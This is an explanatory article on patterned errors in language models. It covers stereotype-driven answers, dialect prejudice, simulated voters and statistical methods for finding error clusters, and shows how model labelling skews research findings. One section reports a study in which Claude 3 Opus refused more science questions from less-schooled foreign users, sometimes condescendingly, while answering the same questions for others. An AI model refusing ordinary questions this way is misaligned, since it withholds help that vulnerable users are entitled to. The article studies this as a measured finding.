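The examples make it fairly clear that the model falls back on stereotypes when mistakes in a sentence keep the grammar from settling the answer. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model answered the carpenter sentence correctly ten times out of ten when it was clean. But with mistakes at the 30% level, it chose the carpenter eight times out of ten, and in one answer explained that "housekeeper" usually refers to a woman. Training another model on text containing such mistakes reduced the effect.

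The larger models did clearly better only on the test where the text contained a right answer that a model with better reading comprehension could find. In one of the team's other two tests, the context doesn't contain the answer to the question, and all three Qwen models leaned towards the gender stereotype about equally. In the other, a model chooses whether a man or a woman should receive some benefit. All three favoured women, and the two larger models did so more.

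### Users with less English or less schooling

In the studies so far, the groups were mostly people shown in pictures or mentioned in sentences. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) tested whether a chatbot's answers get worse depending on who is asking. They put a short autobiography before each multiple-choice question and varied the user's education, English proficiency and country. The questions came from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

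The models tested were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B. The table averages the SciQ results for six users with extensive schooling (one man and one woman from each of the United States, Iran and China) and for six with little schooling. Refusals count as errors.

| Model | Error, more schooling | Error, less schooling | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.9% | 6.3% | 2.3 points | 1.6 |
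| Claude 3 Opus | 5.8% | 14.8% | 9.0 points | 2.6 |
| Llama 3-8B | 10.1% | 25.0% | 14.9 points | 2.5 |

Claude's errors were especially unequal by country. Among less-schooled users, its error rate was about 8% for Americans and 20% for Iranians. Part of the difference comes from refusals. Across the experiments, Claude declined to answer 10.9% of questions from less-schooled foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It sometimes told a user that it didn't want to guess and mislead them, but answered the same question correctly for others. The researchers judged about 44% of its refusals to less-schooled users to be condescending or mocking.

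How much the answers change depends a lot on how the biography is written. In the table, the biographies of users with more schooling were adapted from those of real doctoral students, while the others were written with help from a language model. In a stricter comparison, Poole-Dayan and colleagues used pairs of biographies with nearly identical wording apart from the user's schooling. GPT-4 then showed no significant difference. Llama got about 33% of the SciQ questions wrong even for the highly educated American, three times its error rate with no biography, so any biography of this kind seems to have made it less accurate. The difference remained for Claude, which got 5.9% of the questions wrong for that American user and 30.7% wrong for a less educated Iranian.

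The study is good evidence that a model can serve some users much worse, but it can't establish a trend. Without a biography, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 did about equally well on SciQ, at 95.6% and 96.2%, yet they differed greatly in how they treated users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues say they can't conclude whether model size matters. All three models date from early 2024 and are now out of date. No real users took part, and people rarely give a chatbot a biography of themselves, although assistants that remember earlier conversations may hold similar information.

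### Dialects and names

A model can also infer who someone is from how they write. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues showed that language models produce negative judgments of speakers of African American English even when nobody mentions race. According to the study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), the models' stereotypes of these speakers are more negative than any recorded in experiments with people.

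The preprint also reports that training with human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful and less offensive, did not reduce prejudice against the dialect. It could widen the gap between a model's answers to direct questions about Black people and its judgments of them based on their speech. This compares training methods, not weak and strong models, but it shows that training can reduce visible unequal treatment without reducing the hidden kind.

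Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, found much the same in 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one experiment, the models judged short texts with the same content in Standard American English and African American English. In another, they judged short self-introductions that differed only in the first name.

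| Judgement | African American English, compared with standard English | Black-associated name, compared with a white-associated one |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 points | −0.9 points |
| Intelligent | −18 points | not among the reported effects |
| Self-disciplined | −15 points | −6.0 points |
| Would be hireable | −31 points | +3.1 points |

The figures are differences in how often the models answered yes, averaged over all 19. Every model rated the dialect speakers as less hireable, but rated people with Black-associated names as slightly more hireable than people with white-associated names. Arab-associated names had a larger advantage, 7.6 points, and Hispanic names had none. No single model's difference for Black-associated names was statistically significant, so the evidence is that all 19 differed in the same direction.

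Törnberg suggests that, because auditors often test for name discrimination in hiring, developers have trained their models against it and overcorrected. The dialect, which auditors check less often, still carries a heavy penalty. This explanation is plausible and fits the preprint's result on human feedback, but confirming it would require testing the same models before and after that training.

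These figures are not error rates, because the writers are invented and there is no official answer about their intelligence or self-discipline to compare with. But two texts with the same content give no grounds for different opinions of the writer's intelligence, so at least one of those opinions is in that sense a mistake. The case is less clear for professional tone, because a model's ratings might reflect how employers tend to react. Törnberg replies that the dialect has its own consistent grammar and that nothing in it is inherently unprofessional.

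All 19 models penalised the dialect's tone, by between 14.5 and 98.8 points. A range this wide would justify a comparison by model size or generation, but Törnberg does not report one. The fact that every model penalised the dialect shows only that the unequal treatment was common across developers in early 2026.

### Simulated voters

Unequal errors can also cancel out in an average. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, asked two models to predict how American respondents to a national survey had voted in three presidential elections, based on a profile of each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. They then compared the predicted Democratic vote share with the share the same respondents had reported.

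The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are below, in percentage points. A minus sign means the model predicted too few Democratic votes, and the overall column gives only the size of the error.

| Election | Overall | Men | Women | High school education or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.6 | −8.5 | +3.3 | −4.7 |
| 2016 | 0.1 | −9.4 | +8.6 | −7.6 |
| 2020 | 3.1 | −10.6 | +3.5 | −10.8 |

In 2016 the overall prediction was almost perfect because the model predicted that men would be more Republican and women more Democratic than they were, by nearly the same amount. This makes the overall error in a predicted share more misleading than an overall error rate. A low error rate limits how wrong the model can be about any large group, but errors in a share can cancel out, so the model can be far off for large groups even when the overall error is zero.

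Claude's overall error never exceeded 3.1 points, while that of the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 8.3 points in 2012. Llama understated men's Democratic vote by 12.0 points that year and 13.7 points in 2016, more than Claude did. In 2020, however, Llama's error for men was 2.7 points and Claude's was 10.6. Both models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly in that election. The study tested only two models, and neither was consistently more accurate, so it doesn't show a trend by capability.

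Claude's mistakes were highly repeatable. Claude predicted the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of respondents, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Taking the majority of five predictions did not significantly change either model's largest error for a racial group.

Qi and colleagues traced much of the problem to stereotypes about the labels in the profile. When they gave Claude only a voter's gender, it assigned every man to one party and every woman to the other. With a full profile, it still predicted a gap between men's and women's votes 3.6 times as large as the actual 2020 gap. Leaving gender out of the profile cut the largest gender error from 10.7 to 6.2 points, and leaving out education cut the largest error by education from 10.9 to 3.9 points. Neither change significantly reduced the accuracy of individual predictions.

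Removing race, by contrast, raised the average error across racial groups from 4.3 to 6.1 points, because the rest of the profile doesn't capture how differently those groups vote. Asking for fairness could also increase errors. When Qi and colleagues told Claude not to under-represent the preferences of a voter's racial or ethnic community, its error for Native American voters in 2020 grew from 12.4 to 25.8 points. Claude had already overstated that group's Democratic vote, and the instruction made it overstate the vote even more. The group had only 89 members, so the exact figures are uncertain.

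## How to find a pattern when errors are few

Better models leave fewer errors to study. A model that errs on 2% of 1,000 items makes 20 errors, and some of those may be due to faults in the test. Many groups of interest are also small, like the 89 Native American voters in the simulation, so a good model may make one error or none in each group.

### How much a handful of errors can tell

A subgroup with no observed errors isn't necessarily safe. A model with a 6% error rate has about a one in twenty chance of getting 50 items in a row right. As a rule of thumb, if a model makes no errors on *n* items, its true error rate could be as high as 3 ÷ *n*, or 6% for 50 items.

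Comparing two subgroups takes more items. If their true error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂, the number of items required in each is roughly

items per group = 7.85 × [*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) + *e*₂(1 − *e*₂)] ÷ (*e*₁ − *e*₂)²

The constant 7.85 reflects two conventional choices, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists (its significance level). A tester needs about 280 items per group to tell an error rate of 1% from one of 5%. If a better model cuts these rates to 0.1% and 0.5%, the second is still five times the first, but the tester needs about 2,900 items per group to tell them apart.

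Testing many subgroups causes false alarms. A tester who checks 40 subgroups at the 5% level can expect about two false alarms even if the model's true error rate is the same in all of them, and has an 87% chance of at least one if the tests are independent. Suppose 20 errors fall at random on 20 topics of 50 items each. Nearly nine times out of ten, at least one topic will get three or more errors, at least three times the average. Someone who noticed that topic afterwards could easily mistake it for a weakness.

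The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 subgroups, each must pass at 0.125% instead of 5%, which raises the number of items needed per group from 280 to about 600. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the *m* results from the least to the most likely to arise by chance and finds the last one whose probability is at most 5% × its rank ÷ *m*. It then accepts that result and all those ranked before it. For independent tests, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5% or less.

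### Subgroups named in advance

The simplest method is to label every item by topic, dialect or some other property before seeing any results. The tester then calculates the error rate for each subgroup, with a margin of error, and corrects for the number of subgroups. This works well for weaknesses that somebody expected, but it would have missed the one in the bAbI puzzles.

*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing by subgroup whenever developers change software built on a language model. A single new failure may mean nothing, because the model's answers vary from run to run, and an overall score doesn't show what has broken. The paper describes a rule under which an update fails if it scores below a set threshold, such as the previous version's score, on at least one subgroup. That rule is too strict if the threshold is exactly the old score. With 40 subgroups, random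 variation would almost always cause a new version that is no worse than the old one to score lower on at least one of them.

Running every test after every change is also expensive. Muse and colleagues tried a method called CASPER on programs that repair software. It groups the test cases so that the old version mostly succeeds or mostly fails within each group. It then runs a few cases from each group on the new version, compares the two versions' logs, and ranks the groups by how likely the new version is to do worse on them. The ranking was better than a random order, the only alternative they tested. It can help testers decide what to run first, but they still have to run enough cases to confirm a decline.

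### Matched sets that differ only in a group marker

A tester can use many fewer items by writing each one in several versions that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name. Every group then gets the same items, so differences in difficulty between items no longer distort the comparison between groups.

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) wrote fictional job applications, loan applications and medical cases. Each came in six versions, with names that suggested a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Three Anthropic models and one open Llama model made a decision about each version and gave it a score, without seeing the other five. The researchers submitted each version two or three times to measure how much the answers varied when the input stayed the same. Repeats are necessary even at temperature zero, a setting that is meant to remove randomness.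 In one check, three identical requests at temperature zero produced two different decisions.

Measuring this noise incorrectly can make a pattern appear where none exists. In an early draft of the study, the researchers compared the spread between the highest and lowest of six scores with the difference between two repeated runs. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as a sign of substantial unequal treatment. But six random scores spread more widely than two on average. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the expected spread is 2.53 standard deviations for six scores and 1.13 for two, so the expected ratio is about 2.25 even when the model treats everyone alike. Across 40 combinations of model, task and prompt, the spread exceeded the noise between two runs in 32, but exceeded the noise expected among six scores in only 10.

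Morla and colleagues also shuffled the group labels to get a baseline. For each applicant, they randomly reassigned the six labels among the six scores, then calculated every group's average and the difference between the highest and lowest averages. Repeating this 10,000 times gives the differences that chance alone produces. The probability of a result at least as large as the real one is

*p* = (1 + number of shuffles with a difference at least as large) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles)

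The tester must shuffle labels only within each applicant's set, or the shuffle will mix up strong and weak applicants. The tester must also choose a measure that shuffling can change. Shuffling the labels on one applicant's six scores doesn't change the spread of those scores, so a test based on that spread could never detect anything.

After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction over 34 combinations, four significant results remained, all in hiring. In each, applicants with white men's names had the lowest average score, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. No difference in lending or medical cases remained significant, but those tests could reliably detect only large effects. With 12 cases and three repeats each, the test had a 92% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 standard deviations of the noise, and a 48% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 cases with three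 repeats each.

Names also suggest social class, and the Hispanic names suggest foreign birth, so the method can't isolate race. As in Törnberg's study, a difference in scores isn't an error rate. But scores are useful when errors are rare, because a model can make the same correct decision about everyone and still rate one group consistently lower.

### Clustering the errors

Slice discovery looks for subgroups on which a model does poorly and that nobody has named. Its input is a set of items with the correct answers and the model's answers. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step method.

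The first step converts each item into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that items with similar meanings have similar lists. Domino uses embeddings that place pictures and written phrases in the same space. The second step sorts the items into clusters, choosing those that make the following product as large as possible over the whole dataset, after summing it over the clusters for each item:

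cluster's share × P(embedding) × P(correct answer)^γ × P(model's answer)^γ

Each P is a probability within the cluster. The larger γ is, the more Domino favours clusters in which the model makes the same kind of mistake over clusters of similar content. In the third step, Domino averages the embeddings in a cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and finds the phrase that best matches the difference.

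To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 cases with a known weakness, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The weaknesses came from rare kinds of examples, misleading correlations or wrong labels. Domino found 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On ordinary photographs, the phrase it ranked first named the weakness correctly in 35% to 41% of cases. But for misleading correlations, simply grouping items by the correct answer and the model's answer worked better than Domino's clustering step.

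Researchers can score a method for finding weak spots by testing it on a model with a known one, but real models have an unknown number of them. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022), Plumb, Johnson and colleagues used artificial pictures to control how many weak spots a model had, and found that the number affects how well these methods work. They also introduced another method, PlaneSpot, which reduces each embedding to two dimensions before clustering.

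In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether the clusters lead people to true conclusions. They showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs in which a model often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or a train. The students described the kind of photograph they thought the model had trouble with, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then collected up to 40 photographs matching each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for the object in general.

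| Source of the photographs | Descriptions that were correct |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random selection of the model's errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random selection was statistically significant. The matching pictures came from the same collection the algorithms had searched, so the figures may overstate how well the tools work. The three students who saw a given Domino or PlaneSpot cluster all described it the same way only 25% of the time.

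A cluster of similar pictures was no more likely than average to reflect a real weakness. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for Domino and PlaneSpot clusters overall. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the algorithms select for errors. They may collect the few snowy pictures that a model got wrong and leave out the many it got right, which makes snow look like the cause. A tester should therefore gather all the snowy pictures, or a random sample of them, before concluding anything about snow.

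Later methods address some of these problems. *CB-SLICE* (2026) trains an extra model that represents each item by concepts people can understand. This helps separate cases where the model misjudges a concept from cases where it recognises each concept but the combination is rare. Researchers often guess how many clusters to use. With *CB-SLICE*, they can stop adding clusters when the fit no longer improves, which happened at around five to ten in the paper's experiments.

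*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) uses a person's judgement to guide the search. For example, GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London. An algorithm could pick out a similar error, such as GPT-5's claim that Paris lies south of Ulaanbaatar, and ask a person whether the two belong together. In an experiment with online comments, the best detector for one group of comments reached 85.8% accuracy after learning from 250 labelled examples out of 12,504. Comments about women or Christians were easy to recognise, while some groups defined by readers' reactions, such as sadness, were much harder. People had already defined all these groups, so the experiment tested how few labelled examples a computer needs to learn a known group, not whether it can discover a new one.

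None of this makes up for having too few errors. If a method divides 20 errors among ten clusters, each cluster gets two on average. Almost any two mistakes have something in common, so a shared feature in a cluster that small may not reflect a real pattern.

### Auditing a whole class of subgroups

A multicalibration audit looks for subgroups in which a model is wrong more often than its stated confidence implies. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right 98% of the time when it says it is 98% sure. It is multicalibrated if this also holds, within a small tolerance α, in every subgroup of some large class:

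|average of (outcome − stated probability)| ≤ α, for every subgroup and every level of stated probability

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model is 98% sure of each of 4,000 answers and gets 80 wrong, the number its confidence implies. If 20 of those errors are among 200 questions about drug doses, the model is right on only 90% of those questions, and the audit should flag that group.

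The auditor first chooses a class of subgroups, such as all those that a short decision tree can define from an item's topic, length and language. The auditor then splits the data in half and trains a simple model on the first half to predict the difference between the outcome and the original model's confidence. If the predictions hold on the second half, they point to a subgroup where the original model is overconfident or underconfident. One test on the second half can therefore replace thousands of separate tests, though a richer class requires more data.

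The method requires stated probabilities and can find only subgroups in the chosen class. It measures misplaced confidence, not the error rate, so it will not flag a model that is right 60% of the time on medical questions and assigns those answers 60% confidence, even if the model is much more accurate on everything else.

A related method, multiaccuracy, doesn't require the averages to hold at each level of confidence. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested it for finding slices in photographs. For weaknesses due to rare examples or wrong labels, an average of 64% of the ten items that Domino ranked highest belonged to the true slice. The best of four alternatives, one of which was multiaccuracy, reached about 31%. This shows that an audit can be poor at finding groups that people would recognise, but not that it is poor at detecting misplaced confidence.

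### Sorting errors with a language model

Language models can also read wrong answers and sort them by cause. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) gave an AI judge each wrong answer along with the question, any official answer, and up to three correct answers from other models. The judge listed what a correct solution requires, found the first major error and gave it a short label. It then grouped the labels into categories, revised the categories as it saw more labels, and assigned every error to one of them.

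Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied this to about 7,000 errors from 83 models on 35 datasets and found 17 main categories. The most common was leaving out something the question required (15.6% of errors), followed by misunderstanding the task (11.5%). Logical errors accounted for 9.1%.

Some of these omissions are debatable. When someone asked what the drug Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named the active ingredient and explained what the drug does. The official answer also listed more than a dozen inactive ingredients, so the judge recorded an omission. Many users would have been satisfied with GPT-4o's answer.

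A second AI judge accepted 91% of the individual diagnoses. It also chose an error's assigned category over a random alternative 92% of the time, but a random alternative is easy to reject. The diagnoses were less stable when the researchers reworded the instructions. In 25 of the 100 comparisons they checked by hand, the diagnosis changed to a different error. At that rate, about five diagnoses would change in a set of 20 errors, enough to create or remove an apparent pattern.

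Counting errors by category also can't show whether a new model's weaknesses have changed. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared Gemini 1.5 Flash with the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro and found that Pro made far fewer calculation errors. But a model that makes fewer errors overall will usually make fewer of each kind. To show that calculation improved more than other skills, they would have to compare each category's share of errors between the two models.

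### Short rules that catch many errors

If errors are concentrated, a few simple rules should catch many of them. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) tests this with a system called PALLA. It collects a model's outputs, uses an automatic checker to find the faulty ones, and groups them by type of fault. Another language model then writes rules, in the form of short programs, to recognise the faulty outputs in each group. PALLA keeps a rule only if it catches faulty outputs and rejects few or no valid ones.

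When Qwen2.5-7B wrote in MLIR, a specialised programming language, PALLA learned 20 rules that together caught 74.2% of its errors. One rule, which looked for three commands that don't exist, caught 35%. The table shows the share of errors caught by the three most active rules for each model and task.

| Task | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLIR code | 33.5% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
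| Drug-like molecules | 16.8% | 35.5% | 38.4% |
| Summaries without private details | 75.5% | 48.8% | 42.3% |
| TypeScript code | 75.2% | 16.5% | 35.9% |

All of these models have some concentrated errors, but the concentration doesn't rise steadily with size. The comparison is imperfect because PALLA learned from the same number of outputs for each model, so it had fewer errors to learn from when the model was more accurate. It had far too few for Gemma3-12B in TypeScript, where 95% of the model's code was valid. The 500 samples contained 25 errors, and the resulting rules caught only 4% of the model's errors.

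Rules learned from one model may not work for another. On average, rules learned from a model caught 69.4% of its own MLIR errors, but only 24.4% of other models' errors. For leaked names in summaries, the figures were 83.4% and 68.1%. Rules can also reject good answers from a different model. One TypeScript rule rejected any output that began with a blank, which in Qwen2.5-1.5B almost always meant that no code followed, but Gemma3-12B often began valid programs with an empty line.

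### Testing a suspected weakness

The errors that suggest a pattern can't also confirm it, whichever method is used. In the example of 20 errors scattered over 20 topics, the worst topic might have a 6% error rate by chance, but its rate on new questions would probably be about 2%. The tester should therefore write down the suspected pattern as a rule for choosing items, then apply the rule to new items without knowing which ones the model gets wrong.

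The tester can shuffle the errors to see how bad the worst cluster looks by chance. This means marking 20 random items as errors, running the same search, recording how bad the worst cluster looks, and repeating this many times. If the worst real cluster is no worse than most of the shuffled ones, there is no good evidence of a pattern.

Testers need to oversample rare groups, which means collecting more items from them than a random sample would contain. If 2% of users speak a certain dialect, a random sample would need 14,000 items to include 280 from those users. Collecting those 280 directly is much less work. The tester should still give the group a weight of only 2% when calculating the aggregate error rate.

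If natural examples are scarce, the tester can write new ones. Vendrow and colleagues, for example, turned one suspicious reading question into 100 similar ones. A second set written in the same way but without the suspected difficulty helps the tester avoid mistaking clumsy writing for a weakness of the model. A tester who suspects that a model can't convert cups into grams could compare its performance on 280 recipes that require the conversion and 280 that don't.

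In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026), Cui, Debelak and colleagues combined several of these safeguards. They estimated the difficulty of each question from the answers of thousands of models, which provide far more information than one model's few errors. They then divided the questions into three sets. A language model compared hard and easy questions in the first set and proposed explanations for the difference. The researchers used the second set to select the best explanations and the third to test them.

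One explanation for why some GSM8K problems are hard was that they require a solver to work out a rate, ratio or percentage instead of just applying one. On the third set, the odds that a model of given ability would answer correctly were nearly eight times lower for these problems than for other problems. Another explanation was that roughly 1% of questions have a flawed official answer. When Cui and colleagues edited questions to add or remove a proposed cause, the questions' difficulty changed in the expected direction. This is stronger evidence than comparing existing questions, which may differ in other ways. But these explanations are for questions that many models find hard, and one strong model's remaining errors may be on different questions.

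### Comparing an old model with a new one

The following procedure separates a lower error rate from a change in where the errors fall.

1. Check the official answers and the grading. Before testing the new model, choose the subgroups and the main measure, oversample the rare groups, and set aside half of the items in each subgroup.
2. Run both models on the other half, with the same instructions and at least three attempts per item, and record every answer. If a third model will serve as a second opinion, include it and use a chance-corrected measure of agreement.
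3. Calculate each model's aggregate error rate, weighting the subgroups by their share of real use. Also count the items that the new model usually gets right and the old one didn't, and those where the reverse is true.
4. Divide the new aggregate error rate by the old one, and multiply each subgroup's old error rate by the result. This gives the rates that an even improvement would have produced.
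5. Compare these with the new model's actual rates. For a margin of error, draw random samples of the items with replacement, keeping both models' results for an item together, and repeat the calculation for each sample. Correct for the number of subgroups.
6. Search the new model's errors for patterns that nobody named in advance. Test any that appear on the items set aside, or on new ones, for both models.

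Here is how steps 3 to 5 might turn out for a customer-service assistant.

| Type of question | Share of use | Old error rate | Rate after an even improvement | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 60% | 6% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Technical help | 30% | 10% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Foreign-currency refunds | 10% | 14% | 3.5% | 8% |
| All questions | 100% | 8% | 2% | 2% |

The new model makes a quarter as many errors and is better at every type of question. But its error rate on foreign-currency refunds is more than twice what it would be if errors had fallen by the same proportion on every type, and these questions now account for 40% of all errors, up from 17.5%. A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance with 1,000 questions of each type, but it could well be with 100 of each.

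The baseline in step 4 detects changes in the ratio between subgroups, not in the gap. Here the gap between refunds and billing narrowed from 8 points to 7. A tester who chose the gap as the main measure in step 1 should instead calculate the baseline by subtracting the same number of points from each old rate.

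## What patterned errors do to research data labelled by models

Social scientists used to pay people to read thousands of tweets, news reports or job adverts and record whether each one had some property, such as being uncivil. Many now use a language model instead, then compare how often the label occurs in two groups. Researchers can calculate how much a pattern in the model's errors distorts this comparison, and a labeller that makes a fifth as many errors as another can still lead to a worse answer.

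### Why random errors shrink a difference and group-related errors create one

Suppose each text's label is either yes or no. A labeller misses a fraction *m* of the true yeses and turns a fraction *f* of the true noes into yeses. If the true share of yeses in a group is *p*, the recorded share is

recorded share = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f* = *f* + (1 − *m* − *f*)*p*

If *m* and *f* are the same in both groups, the first *f* cancels when we subtract one group's share from the other's:

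recorded difference = (1 − *m* − *f*) × true difference

If a labeller flips 10% of labels at random, then *m* = *f* = 0.1, and the measured difference is on average 80% of the true difference. A true difference of 10 points becomes 8, and a difference of zero stays zero.

If the labeller treats the groups differently, *f* no longer cancels. It is then easier to count each wrong yes as +1, each wrong no as −1 and each correct label as 0, which gives a formula that holds for any labeller:

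recorded difference = true difference + (average error in group 1 − average error in group 2)

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a model that scores one group slightly too high and the other too low by the same amount. The errors average zero over the whole dataset, but the measured difference between the groups is off by the difference between their average errors.

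Now take 10,000 texts, half from each group, and suppose that 30% of the texts in both groups are truly yeses.

| Labeller | Labels wrong | Yeses, group 1 | Yeses, group 2 | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips labels at random | 10% | 34% | 34% | 0 on average |
| Errs only in group 1, from no to yes | 2% | 34% | 30% | 4 points |

The second labeller makes only 200 errors, but they are all in group 1, where they affect 4% of the 5,000 texts. The resulting false difference between the groups is more than four times its standard error, so a researcher would report it with confidence. Labelling more texts would only make the false finding look more certain. The 19 models that rated African American English as less professional would make such errors if someone used them to compare the tone of different groups' posts.

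The second, more accurate labeller gives the better estimate when the true difference is large enough. If its errors still affect 4% of group 1, its estimate is off by 4 points whatever the true difference. The random labeller underestimates the difference by a fifth, which is more than 4 points once the true difference exceeds 20 points.

### How often model labels lead to a wrong conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured the problem using 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets that already had human labels. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they checked whether a label was significantly more common in one set of texts than in another, first with the human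 labels and then with each model's.

The table shows how often the models' labels led to a different conclusion from the human labels. A false difference appears only in the model's labels, a missed difference appears only in the human labels, and a reversed difference is significant in both but in opposite directions. The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels.

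| Labeller | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 31.0% | 43.8% | 9.5% | 42.2% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Labels chosen at random | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

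The largest Llama model missed far fewer real differences than the smallest, but it reported false ones just as often. From the smallest model to the largest, the rate of false differences fell by about five percentage points in Gemma 3 and six in Qwen2.5, but rose by almost four in Qwen3.

The comparison makes the small models look better than they are, because very noisy labels rarely show a significant difference, true or false. This is also why random labels produced so few false differences. A better model makes fewer random errors, so any group-related errors it still makes are more likely to produce a significant difference. The rate of false differences can therefore stay level even if group-related errors become somewhat rarer.

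Many of the wrong conclusions were also near misses. If the human labels gave a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels gave 0.04, the study counted a false difference. The rate of wrong conclusions approached 70% close to the 0.05 threshold. About half of the hypotheses came from automatic splits of the texts, for example by keyword or length, and not from the original data on authors or parties. All the models tested are now out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

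The evidence that high accuracy doesn't reliably prevent wrong conclusions should stay relevant for longer. On several tasks, some combinations of model and prompt scored above 0.93 on F1, a standard measure of labelling accuracy with a maximum of 1, yet led to wrong conclusions more than half the time. Baumann and colleagues simulated labellers with the same F1 scores as the models but purely random errors. For several models and tasks, the models' labels led to more wrong conclusions than the simulated ones, which suggests that the models' errors were related to the groups being compared.

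The study's title alludes to "p-hacking", in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. Someone who tried all the models and prompts in the study could have produced a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed.

### Labellers with similar accuracy and different findings

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) uses a simulation of 10,000 patients to show how much two accurate labellers can differ. Half the patients receive a new drug that multiplies the odds of a side effect by 2.7. A labeller reads each patient's notes and records whether they mention the side effect.

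| Labeller | Accuracy | Estimated effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85% | × 1.9 |
| Misses side effects mainly in patients on the new drug | 94% | × 1.4 |
| Misses side effects mainly in the other patients | 94% | × 4.2 |

Yang and Wang chose these error patterns, so the simulation can't show how common they are. The third labeller also does only slightly worse than the random one. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, its estimate is off by 0.43, compared with 0.38 for the random labeller and 0.63 for the second.

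They also replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight models. The first study was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 young pupils. Trained raters had scored the pupils' essays, and the programme's effect on social studies writing was 0.44. With the models' scores, it ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Random scoring errors may account for much of the shortfall, at least if the effect is in standard deviations, as such figures usually are. Scores that correlate at 0.65 with the human ones and differ from them only by random noise would give an effect of about 0.29. But noise can't explain why the largest effect came from Gemma-3-27B, with a correlation of 0.65, rather than from gpt-oss-120B, which had the highest correlation at 0.73.

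The second study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. The human labels showed that it does, but labels from two of the eight models showed the opposite. This is strong evidence that the choice of model matters, but weaker evidence that accurate labellers can mislead, because the models often disagreed with the human labels and with each other. Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-120B, whose labels led to opposite conclusions, labelled half of the news items differently.

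In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (November 2026), Timoneda and Vallejo Vera compared the errors of generative models, such as GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4, with those of RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that they trained on human-labelled examples from each task. One task was to decide whether tweets by members of Congress were uncivil. On average, two generative models both mislabelled 52% of the tweets that at least one of them got wrong, compared with 13% if their errors had been independent. The same overlap between RoBERTa and the generative models was 24%. The five best generative setups all mislabelled the same 298 tweets, and RoBERTa labelled 182 of those correctly.

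These shared errors were related to party. The human labels marked Republicans' tweets as uncivil less often than Democrats'. All ten generative setups reversed this difference, and in eight the reversed difference was statistically significant. A researcher who checked the result with a second generative model would therefore have found the same false difference.

RoBERTa was the most accurate labeller on the tweets, and its estimate closely matched the human one. On a second task, about political threats in news articles, the most accurate generative model, GPT-5.5 with worked examples, also came close to the human estimate. On a third, about campaign advertisements, both RoBERTa and the best generative models came close. So the most accurate labellers often give good estimates. However, RoBERTa had an advantage because it was trained on the same human labels that served as the benchmark.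 If the people who labelled the tweets were more lenient towards one party, RoBERTa would have learned the same leniency.

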